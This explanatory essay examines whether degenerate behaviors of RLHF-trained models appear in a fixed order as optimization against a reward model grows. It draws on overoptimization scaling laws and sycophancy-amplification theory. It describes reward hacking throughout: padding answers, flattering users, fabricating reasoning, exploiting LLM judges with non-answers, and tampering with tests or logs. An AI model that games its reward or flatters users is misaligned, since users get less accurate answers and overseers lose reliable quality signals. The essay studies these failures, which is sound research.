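# The order in which degenerate behaviors appear as RLHF optimization increases

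## What does it mean to optimize harder against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to those comparisons so that it can score any answer. The developers then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score highly.

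A reward model's score is a stand-in for what people want, and training on it improves the answers up to a point. Past that point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimization*. In a common account, answers first grow longer and more hedged, then fill up with lists and headings, then start to flatter the user, and finally become repetitive or incoherent. Putting these behaviors in order requires a measure of how much optimization has occurred, and there are several.

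### How a reward model gets its scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, laid out the recipe at OpenAI. They showed labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with a new output layer that emits a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training adjusts the model until the difference between two scores predicts the labeler's choice:

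P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))))

When two responses have equal scores, labelers should pick each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they should pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

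Nothing in training ties the reward model to the labelers' actual reasons, so any feature that tended to accompany the chosen answer can raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. They added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the worse version higher in about 66% of cases, and the one with 6.7 billion did so in about 26%. A feature like this is called an *exploit* when a policy learns to produce it.

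### What the policy maximizes

The policy starts as a copy of a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. That starting point is the *base policy*, π₀. For each response y, the policy π then receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the base policy. If the policy is ten times as likely as the base policy to produce some response, the log ratio is log 10 ≈ 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the base policy, in *nats* (units of the natural logarithm). So training maximizes the average reward model score minus β times the KL divergence.

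Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here, because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on text unlike its training comparisons. A smaller *KL coefficient* β permits more drift, so it is often easier to use the *optimization strength* η = 1/β. The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as the base policy reweighted by the exponential of η times the reward. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Stiennon and colleagues used, approach this solution by gradual updates.

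There is also a way to optimize against a reward model with no policy training at all. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence has a tidy formula, and the derivation is short. Rank all possible responses by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The base policy then draws a rank u uniformly, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

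KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999 ≈ 5.91 nats.

The derivation implicitly assumes that the base policy almost never draws the same response twice, but many papers used the formula as an equality anyway. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, close to exact when repeats are unlikely and far too high when they are common. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so its KL divergence can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula should be fine for paragraph-length answers, but it is not for one-word answers.

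### Three axes that are not the same axis

Plots of "more optimization" put one of three quantities on the horizontal axis: training steps, KL divergence from the base policy, or the reward model's score. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert sketches the usual curve against training steps and remarks that the same relationship appears against KL divergence. The curve's shape carries over from one axis to the other, but positions along the axis do not.

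Optimization against a reward model can be measured in training steps or in KL divergence from the initial policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the step count. With a strong penalty, the divergence levels off even as training continues. Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare runs with different KL penalty coefficients (β).

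Policies with the same reward model score can have different KL divergences from the base policy, too. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average score, a PPO policy is farther from the base policy than best-of-n is, although labelers judged the two about equally good. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with reinforcement learning needing much more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot while adding little divergence. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

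Measuring optimization by the reward model's score makes the two methods look more alike, but reinforcement learning still starts with a larger shortfall in real quality and then reaches a higher peak. Scores also have no common unit, so a score of 2 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 2 from another.

The choice of axis matters most when comparing different runs. Within a single run, the three quantities mostly rise together, so if length starts to increase before flattery on one axis, it does so on the others. The exception is a run whose KL divergence has levelled off, because behavior can keep changing while the run stays at the same point on that axis. Across runs, the order on one axis may not hold on another, so a length study plotted against steps and a flattery study plotted against KL divergence do not together establish which behavior appears first, even if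 both studies are sound.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Tracking true quality with human raters would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, then fitted smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score as optimization increased.

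The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL, and the base policy's average set to zero, two formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The β in these formulas is a fitted constant for how fast the gains erode. It is not the KL coefficient, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. The constants differ between the two methods.

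The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so it declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, which cannot be right, and they acknowledge that it probably fails there.

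Larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, so their gains eroded more slowly. Policy size made little difference, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their training settings.

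For the gold score to fall and not just flatten, the proxy has to go wrong outside the range of its training comparisons. In the paper's example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If the proxy were only the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, a fixed share of each gain in the proxy would be noise, but the gold score would still rise. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized policy does get better at earning reward, and the reward is the wrong target.

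*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that later work found the same rise and fall in other methods that select among samples and in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The 2022 curves lacked a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the achievable gain grows like √min{log M, K}, so more divergence improves quality only until K reaches log M. The safe budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the comparisons adds about 0.69 nats to it.

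They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The fit for the height of the gold peak is very good, and growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly out. A plain log M does about as well for the smallest proxies, however, so the square root is less secure than the logarithm. The experiments measured how high the peak is, and the advice on where to set the budget leans on the theorem. They also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training and no human labels. (The letter β appears in this paper as well, once for label noise and once for what is here called η.)

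The proxy in the proof is the best estimate of gold reward that the comparisons allow, and the gold score levels off and never drops when a policy is optimized against it. Limited data alone therefore need not cause a drop. The drop in real curves has to come from reward models that make worse mistakes than the limited data makes unavoidable, and those mistakes could be of any kind.

### The behaviors in the claimed order

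The claimed order has six behaviors. The samples below are invented answers to the question "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" A good answer would be "About ten minutes."

| Behavior | Definition | Invented sample |
|---|---|---|
| Length inflation | The answer grows longer without telling the user more. | "For a firm yolk, boil the egg for about ten minutes, since boiling time is what determines how firm a yolk becomes." |
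| Hedging | The answer piles up qualifications that reflect no real uncertainty. | "It may take roughly ten minutes, though results could vary depending on a number of factors." |
| List and heading overuse | The answer breaks into bullets, headings and bold text where a sentence would do. | "**Overview** • Eggs need heat **Timing** • Ten minutes **Key point** • Timing matters" |
| Sycophancy | The answer agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of accuracy. | "Great instinct! Three minutes, as you suggest, is perfect for a firm yolk." |
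| Repetition | The same words or phrases recur with no purpose. | "Boil it ten minutes for a firm yolk, a firm yolk, a firm yolk, a firm yolk" |
| Incoherence | The text stops making sense as an answer or as language. | "Ten the yolk assured minutes of thorough egg wherein firmly helpful." |

The boundaries between these behaviors are less distinct than they look in a table. Wang and colleagues group repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases under verbosity, as ways of padding an answer. A study that only counts tokens will record all three as length and cannot show which appeared first.

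The gold curve is no help in sorting them out. It shows where on the axis quality falls, and nothing in it identifies the behavior responsible. The one worked example that Gao and colleagues print, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, fits none of the six labels well. Best-of-10 picks "A sponge". Best-of-100 picks a one-sentence description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The answer is simply wrong. (Single questions are noisy, and the gold score recovers at much larger n.)

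The curve can also miss a behavior entirely. The gold model is a reward model fitted to human choices, and Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation that the setup ignores any gap between those choices and what people really want. If the gold model also overrates long answers, answers could grow too long from the first update while the gold score kept rising. In a footnote, they report that optimized policies in other experiments gave very long answers where a short one would have been better.

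## Who says there is an order, and what would show it?

The claimed order has three likely sources: the survey by Wang and colleagues, Lambert's book and lectures on RLHF, and a 2023 conference talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the gold-reward study. Wang and colleagues describe a different sequence. Lambert lists symptoms, and the written record of Schulman's talk gives no order. None of these accounts is based on measurements of when each behavior begins.

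### A sequence with length and flattery in the same stage

The survey contains a list, a ranking and a sequence, and readers can easily blend them.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better, shows up as verbosity, sycophancy, invented justifications and overfitting to benchmarks as models scale and "optimization intensifies". This supports the claim that all of these become more of a problem with larger models and harder optimization, but not that they appear in the order listed.

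The ranking appears in their chapter on language models, where they describe the exploitation of writing style, and above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Their reason is that raters find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, but they give no count of cases. Even a reliable count would not show which behavior appears first. If flattery started within the first hundred steps in one run out of twenty, and padding started late in every run, padding would be far more common even though flattery came first wherever it occurred.

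They call the sequence an escalating hierarchy. In it, policies first exploit surface features that correlate with high scores, such as length or agreement. Policies then fabricate reasoning, because a made-up argument can earn the same score as a sound one. With more optimization, they manipulate the judge, and eventually they tamper with the tests, tools or logs that produce the reward.

The claimed order mostly disappears when individual behaviors are compared. The hierarchy puts length, formatting and sycophancy all at the surface level, so it doesn't show which appears first, and it gives incoherent text no level. Wang and colleagues also distinguish stock phrases of agreement from whole arguments built to suit the user's beliefs. They name these arguments, the deeper kind of sycophancy, after the second level but classify them under the first.

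It is also unclear what drives a policy up the hierarchy. Wang and colleagues attribute the progression to optimization pressure in their introduction, but to the policy's capability when they define the levels. The typical settings also differ by level, from preference training for surface features to coding agents and tool use for tampering. A chatbot with no access to its tests can't reach the last level, however long its training lasts. The hierarchy therefore distinguishes kinds of systems at least as much as stages of a training run.

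The most direct evidence for escalation in the survey is an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained assistants on a series of environments running from mild gaming to manipulation of the reward itself. Assistants that had succeeded at the milder forms were more likely to attempt the serious ones. But the experimenters chose the order of the environments, so their result shows that early hacks make later ones easier to pick up, not which would come first if all of them were available from the start. Wang and colleagues describe padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning under overoptimization as complementary strategies that together widen the gap between proxy and true reward, which sounds more like behaviors appearing together than one after another.

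### Lists of symptoms

Lambert gives the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models as four groups:

- stock phrases such as "Certainly!"
- uninformative answers, through repetition and hedging
- pandering, through self-doubt, sycophancy and too many apologies
- misaligned behavior such as refusing harmless requests

The behaviors are grouped by kind, with no mention of when they appear. Repetition and hedging share an entry, although the claimed order puts them near opposite ends. Lambert adds that researchers do not know which kinds of training error produce these failures.

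Lambert's next chapter opens with optimization that has gone "off the rails": readable math with wildly wrong answers, repeated text, sudden switches of language, and stray special characters. He does not write that a run passes through the previous chapter's symptoms before reaching these. A reader who goes straight from one chapter to the next may well infer a progression from mild to severe, which is a reasonable guess.

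In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert comes closer to giving an order. He calls length the surface feature that earns the most reward and the easiest one to overoptimize. Discussing a sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, he also gives his intuition that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. If both remarks are right, length should rise first. This is a sensible prediction, but he presents no data on timing. His slide on what overoptimized models sound like has the same groups as the book, above a line that repeats the word "Javascript".

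One behavior on these lists, refusing harmless requests, may not depend on the amount of optimization. Llama 2's chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and people blamed too much RLHF. Lambert thinks that is inaccurate, because the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt also shaped the behavior. If a model refuses because its developers asked for caution, its refusals don't begin at a particular level of optimization.

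Schulman's talk is the hardest of the three to interpret. The official abstract of *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result developers want and the one they get, but it mentions no specific behaviors. Lambert's notes on the talk, published on Interconnects as *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, mention repetitive samples as one sign of overoptimization.

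Lambert and Calandra (2023) give a fuller list in their position paper, *The Alignment Ceiling*. They write that ChatGPT showed verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging, and they credit a 2023 work by Schulman, presumably this talk. The list starts with "such as" and ends with "and more", so there is no reason to read it as a sequence. If it were one, it would put repetition before hedging, the reverse of the claimed order.

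All of these lists describe models that companies chose to release. A company will release a checkpoint that is a little wordy but not one that writes gibberish, whether the gibberish started early or late in training. Interconnects describes a related filter: human raters will probably reject repetitive samples in the next round of comparisons, so the next reward model will correct the problem. The symptoms that users know best are therefore the ones that raters and developers let through. The lists would look the same whether gibberish came last or came early and someone fixed the run.

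### Studies that come close

No known study tracks several of the six behaviors through one training run and reports when each begins. One could easily exist in an appendix, but the best-known sources for the order do not rely on one. Two works from 2026 come close to this kind of study.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) aims to reduce sycophancy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which trains a policy by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. It plots reward, KL divergence and response length for three versions of the training. In the simplest version, reward rose early and then the run collapsed, with KL divergence climbing and answers shrinking towards the shortest length allowed. A minimum length stabilized the second version, and the final version kept KL divergence close to zero. Plotting several quantities on one axis is the right approach, but length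 is the only one of the three that is a behavior. Length also fell, whereas the claimed order has it rising, because the policy exploited the reward by stopping early.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer. In almost every run, the incidence of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after what the paper calls the "onset" of hacking. The exception was a run with a formatting shortcut on a dataset called VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers asked the model to produce each pattern 300 times and found it much worse at the formatting one. So a behavior can spread slowly because the policy is bad at producing it, even when it is rewarded. This measurement doesn't show which shortcut starts earlier, though, because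 it counts steps from each run's own onset.

The full study may be missing partly because failures go unpublished. In *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from small training runs, Verma (2026) complains that published papers leave out failures, so the record is mostly the small fraction of runs that worked. People also tend to stop a run once the model starts repeating itself, and few write up how it got there. Verma gives step counts for some failures, such as a search agent whose entropy (the variety in its choice of words) collapsed at step 30 and a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Neither is one of the six behaviors, and the book covers verifiable rewards, such as unit tests and exact-match checks, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

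### What a measured order needs

Measuring the order in which failures appear requires a detector for each behavior, a base rate, a criterion for onset, a common axis for comparing onsets, and repeated runs, whereas listing the failures requires only that someone saw each one.

A *detector* is a rule or a model that decides whether a response shows the behavior. Counting tokens is enough for length, and a simple pattern match will find most lists. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it can only appear when the user has given the model something to agree with. Detecting it takes a special set of prompts and a judge that can tell flattery from honest agreement.

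Detector errors shift the measured onset of a behavior. Suppose the base policy flatters in 2% of responses, and onset is defined as double the base rate, or 4%. A detector that catches every case but also flags 10% of clean responses reports a base rate of 2% + 9.8% = 11.8%, so it records onset at 23.6%. The policy reaches that reading only when it flatters in about 15% of responses. If the detector for lists has no false alarms, sycophancy will then seem to appear much later than lists, even if both behaviors grew at the same pace.

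The base policy already produces some lists and hedges because some of the human demonstrations it learned from contain them. The *base rate* of a behavior is how often the base policy shows it. A behavior must therefore count as having appeared only when its frequency exceeds the base rate by a stated amount, called the *onset criterion*.

The easiest way to get the *common axis* is to score every behavior on the same checkpoints of the same run. Whether the plot uses steps or KL divergence rarely affects the order within that run, for the reasons given earlier. The prompts matter too, because lists are common in answers to "how do I" questions and rare in answers to yes-or-no ones. This makes it hard to compare a list rate from one prompt set with a length average from another.

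*Repeated runs* guard against luck. If two behaviors start together and noise decides which one crosses its threshold first, a prediction that length comes first will be right in half of all runs. It will be right in three runs out of three one time in eight, and in five out of five one time in 32. Repeating the run with new random seeds but the same reward model tests only that reward model, so a claim about RLHF in general also requires runs with different reward models.

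### The criterion can decide the order

The onset criterion looks like a technicality, but it can reverse the result. Take an invented run. At the start, responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and 10% of them contain lists. A yes-or-no feature with rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which for 10% is 30 percentage points. The run then passes through three checkpoints:

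| | Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 200 | 240 | 300 | 420 |
| Responses with lists | 10% | 20% | 45% | 90% |

Now apply three reasonable definitions of onset to the same numbers:

| Onset means | Length threshold | List threshold | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the starting value | 400 tokens, reached at C | 20%, reached at A | Lists |
| One standard deviation above the start | 240 tokens, reached at A | 40%, reached at B | Length |
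| Half of the total rise by C | 310 tokens, reached at C | 50%, reached at C | Neither |

The rows describe the same run, so "lists came first", "length came first" and "they rose together" are all correct reports of it. By checkpoint B, length has covered 45% of its eventual rise and lists have covered 44%. The third definition has its own weakness, because it depends on where the run stops.

The reversal would usually appear with other numbers too. Any yes-or-no behavior with a base rate below one half has a standard deviation larger than that rate, so the rate doubles before it rises by one standard deviation. Length usually rises by one standard deviation well before it doubles, and here its standard deviation is a fifth of its average. Researchers will therefore tend to find that lists or flattery come first if they measure by doubling, and that length comes first if they measure by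 standard deviations.

Rare behaviors make this worse. If the base policy repeats itself in 0.1% of responses, repetition "starts" at 0.2% by the doubling rule and at about 3.3% by the standard-deviation rule. At 0.2%, a sample of 500 responses would contain one repetitive response on average. If the base policy never repeats itself, doubling is meaningless, and a single repetitive response counts as the onset.

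Defining onset by a test of statistical significance makes the order depend on the sample size. Suppose onset is the first checkpoint at which the average is two standard errors above its starting value, and the starting values are known exactly. With 20 responses per checkpoint, the standard error is about 9 tokens for length and 6.7 points for lists. At checkpoint A, length has risen by 40 tokens, well over the 18 it needs, while lists have risen by 10 points, short of the 13.4 they need, so length comes first. With 100 responses per checkpoint, both pass at A and neither comes first. The smaller study would have found an order only because the rise in length is easier to detect.

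Researchers can decide before the run what counts as a behavior appearing, then publish the full curve for every behavior so that others can apply a different criterion. An order is probably real if it holds whether the criterion is a doubling, a number of standard deviations or a share of the total rise, but the invented run has no such order.

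## Why would one behavior appear before another?

Without a measured sequence, the best argument for an order comes from the training objective. The objective has an exact solution for every optimization strength η, so we can calculate how often a behavior appears as η increases. That frequency depends on how often the base policy already shows the behavior and how much extra score the behavior earns.

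### The policy that training aims for

Training maximizes the average reward minus the KL divergence divided by η. The best possible policy is

π_η(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(η · r) under the base policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. For any policy π,

average reward − KL(π ‖ π₀)/η = (log Z)/η − KL(π ‖ π_η)/η

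The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_η and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

Suppose the base policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At η = 1 the probabilities become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At η = 3 they are 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86. The middle answer's probability rises and then falls as the highest-scoring answer becomes more likely, so a behavior that appears early need not last. An answer the base policy never gives has probability zero at every η.

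A developer usually fixes η and trains for many steps, so the number of steps is not the same as η. The two are equivalent in an idealized run where each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ε · r) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, because k updates then produce exactly the policy for η = kε. Real updates only approximate this, and the difference matters.

### How fast a behavior grows

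Let g be any number that can be read off a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that as η increases, the average of g changes at the rate

Cov(g, r)

with the covariance taken under the policy at the current η. (They write β for what is called η here.)

The average of g under π_η is A/Z, where A and Z are the base policy's averages of g · exp(η · r) and exp(η · r). Differentiating either one with respect to η puts a factor of r inside the average. By the quotient rule, the derivative of A/Z is the average of g · r under π_η minus the product of the averages of g and r, which is the covariance of g and r under π_η.

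A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. A behavior therefore grows quickly if responses vary widely in how much of it they show and those with more of it score higher. It doesn't change if every response shows it equally or if it is uncorrelated with the score.

Longer responses can appear before other degenerate behaviors because every response has a length and lengths vary widely. Assume that a base policy's response lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. If the reward model adds 0.025 points per token, an increase of one standard deviation adds 1 point, and the average length at optimization strength η is 200 + 40η. The average therefore rises steadily from the start, with no threshold.

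For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance between the behavior and reward is p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the behavior's current rate and Δ is its reward premium, the average score of responses with the behavior minus the average score of responses without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of one half, 0.0475 at 5%, and almost zero for a behavior that appears once in a billion responses. A rare behavior therefore gains very few percentage points at first, even with a large premium.

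Shapira and colleagues also have an exact formula for the total change since the base policy, which is their main amplification theorem:

average of g under π_η − average of g under π₀ = Cov₀(g, exp(η · r)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. For a yes-or-no behavior with base rate p, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(η · r) over base-policy responses with and without the behavior. The behavior becomes more common than under the base policy exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. At small η, this happens when responses with the behavior have a higher average score than responses without it. At large η, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring responses, so the direction of the change can reverse.

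Sycophancy can rise and then fall as optimization increases. In one constructed example, every response that agrees with the user scores 1, while 1% of the responses that correct the user score 10 and the rest score 0. Half of the base policy's responses agree. The average correction scores only 0.1, so agreement rises at first, to about 54% at η = 0.24. It then falls as the high-scoring corrections become more common, returning to 50% by η = 0.39 and reaching about 1% at η = 1. A study that stopped at η = 0.2 would find sycophancy increasing, while one that measured only η = 1 would find that optimization nearly eliminates it.

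### When a behavior takes over

The formula simplifies if the premium Δ stays constant and the behavior is independent of everything else that affects the score. The odds of the behavior are then its base odds multiplied by exp(ηΔ):

p_η / (1 − p_η) = [p / (1 − p)] · exp(ηΔ)

Half of all responses show the behavior when the odds equal 1, which happens at

η* = ln((1 − p)/p) / Δ

η* grows only logarithmically as the behavior becomes rarer, and doubling the premium halves η*. The values of p and Δ below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

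| Behavior | Base rate p | Premium Δ | η when the rate doubles | η* (half of responses) | η at 90% of responses | Cost of full adoption (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 3.04 | 1.2 |
| List | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 2.3 |
| Flattery | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 3.68 | 6.43 | 3.0 |
| Nonsense string | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 0.14 | 4.14 | 4.58 | 20.7 |

The η* column reproduces the claimed order, with length first, then lists, flattery and nonsense. This order depends on the values in the two columns before it. If the flattery premium is 2 instead of 0.8, η* for flattery drops to 1.47, and flattery comes before lists. If instead the nonsense premium is 10, η* for nonsense drops to 2.07, and nonsense comes before lists. The objective allows either value.

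The order here also depends on the onset criterion. Under the 90% criterion, nonsense appears before flattery, because a large premium makes the switch abrupt once it begins. Under the doubling criterion, nonsense appears before every other behavior, although a rise from one response in a billion to two would be too small to notice.

Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model fits its comparisons perfectly, the premium for agreement equals labelers' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. By the preference formula, the flattery premium of 0.8 corresponds to labelers choosing the flattering answer about 69% of the time, and a premium of 2 to 88%. Labelers could plausibly favor flattery 88% of the time on some kinds of prompts. A premium of 5 for nonsense would require them to choose nonsense over a real answer 99.3% of the time, which they would never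 do, so it could only come from the reward model misjudging text unlike anything in its comparisons. Preference data can therefore give a rough idea of where length or flattery falls in the order, but not where nonsense does.

The last column is the KL divergence needed to make a behavior appear in every response while changing nothing else. Each response that shows the behavior becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p). It is small for long answers and very large for nonsense. This is the best reason to expect nonsense last, and it is a stronger reason when the order is measured by KL divergence than by η. If the four invented behaviors are treated as independent, the policy is about 4.7 nats from the base policy when flattery reaches half of responses and about 13.5 nats away when nonsense does, although η rises only from 3.68 to 4.14. The two would look nearly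 simultaneous in a plot against η but far apart in a plot against KL divergence.

A KL penalty discourages rare outputs, but a large enough scoring error can outweigh it. For a string with a base rate of 10⁻⁹, η* is 20.7/Δ, which shrinks towards zero as the error grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate reward errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to ignore.

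Best-of-n differs from reinforcement learning because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Shapira and colleagues' version of the theorem for best-of-n replaces exp(η · r) with the response's rank, from 0 to 1, raised to the power n − 1. If a nonsense string already outscores every real answer, raising its lead from 5 to 10 doesn't make best-of-n select it more often. Best-of-n selects the string whenever it is among the n draws. At a base rate of 10⁻⁹, it would take about 700 million draws to have an even chance of that. The order in which behaviors appear can therefore differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, even with the same base policy and reward model.

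### Behaviors that come together

The formula for η* assumes that behaviors are independent, but real ones are not. For example, lists tend to be long, and a nonsense string can't also be a flattering answer.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 to the reward for answers with lists and nothing for length. As before, 10% of the base policy's answers contain lists and 30% are long, but now 80% of the answers with lists are long, compared with about 24% of the others. Long answers therefore become more common as lists do. Half of the answers are long at η = 2.04, and half contain lists at η = 2.20. A researcher would report that length came first and might conclude that the reward model favors long answers, when it only favors lists. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to score pairs of responses that differ only in length or only in format.

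When behaviors exclude each other, as the three answers in the first example do, the one with the highest base rate is the most frequent at first, and the one with the highest reward eventually becomes the most frequent. If two such behaviors have base rates p₁ and p₂ and reward premiums Δ₁ and Δ₂, and the second is rarer but has the larger premium, it overtakes the first at η = ln(p₁/p₂)/(Δ₂ − Δ₁).

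### Training has to find the behavior first

The formulas describe the best possible policy. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO is designed to approximate this policy when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough. But training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁹ might dominate the best possible policy at η = 5 and still never appear during training.

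Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested something close to the covariance rule. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. The only reward came from another language model that judged whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept non-answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 patterns like these and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates, scaled the result by the number of responses per step, and called it the pattern's *exposure*.

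Only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the patterns naturally. Training would probably never have found one without help, so the researchers planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. Some pattern then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in 6 of those 12 runs, and the most frequent pattern came first in 2.

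At the start of training, exposure is roughly the covariance rule because p(1 − p) is almost the same as p. Lyu and colleagues also tried a refined score, which multiplies the pattern's rate by the gap between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate, then divides by the standard deviation of the reward. The numerator is exactly the covariance between the pattern and the reward. In the 24 core runs, this score ranked a pattern that took hold above one that didn't 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for plain exposure.

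The refined score also helps explain why patterns took hold only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to the hard problems and more than 60% of answers to the easy ones. An accepted "{" scores higher than rejected wrong answers but no higher than accepted correct ones. An exploit's reward advantage depends on the policy's other responses, so the same exploit can take over on one set of prompts and not on another.

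The timing in these runs differs from the formula for η*. The step at which a pattern took hold was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, so a pattern ten times rarer took about ten times as long, whereas in the ideal policy it would only add about 2.3/Δ to η*. Rarity seems to delay a pattern much more in training than in the ideal policy, probably because the model learns about a pattern only from responses that contain it. Applied to the invented table, 1/(pΔ) gives relative waiting times of 3.3 for long answers, 10 for lists, 25 for flattery and 200 million for nonsense. Raising the flattery premium to 2 gives flattery the same wait as lists, but raising the nonsense premium to 10 still leaves a wait of 100 million. A single run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 responses. So gibberish that depends on one very rare string should appear last in practice, if at all, even where the ideal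 policy would adopt it early.

The first pattern to take hold was sometimes replaced. In three of four runs designed so that the more frequent pattern had the lower acceptance rate, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. This is consistent with the covariance being taken under the current policy. Once the first pattern appears in most responses, the average reward is close to that pattern's reward, so only a pattern with a higher reward can still become more frequent.

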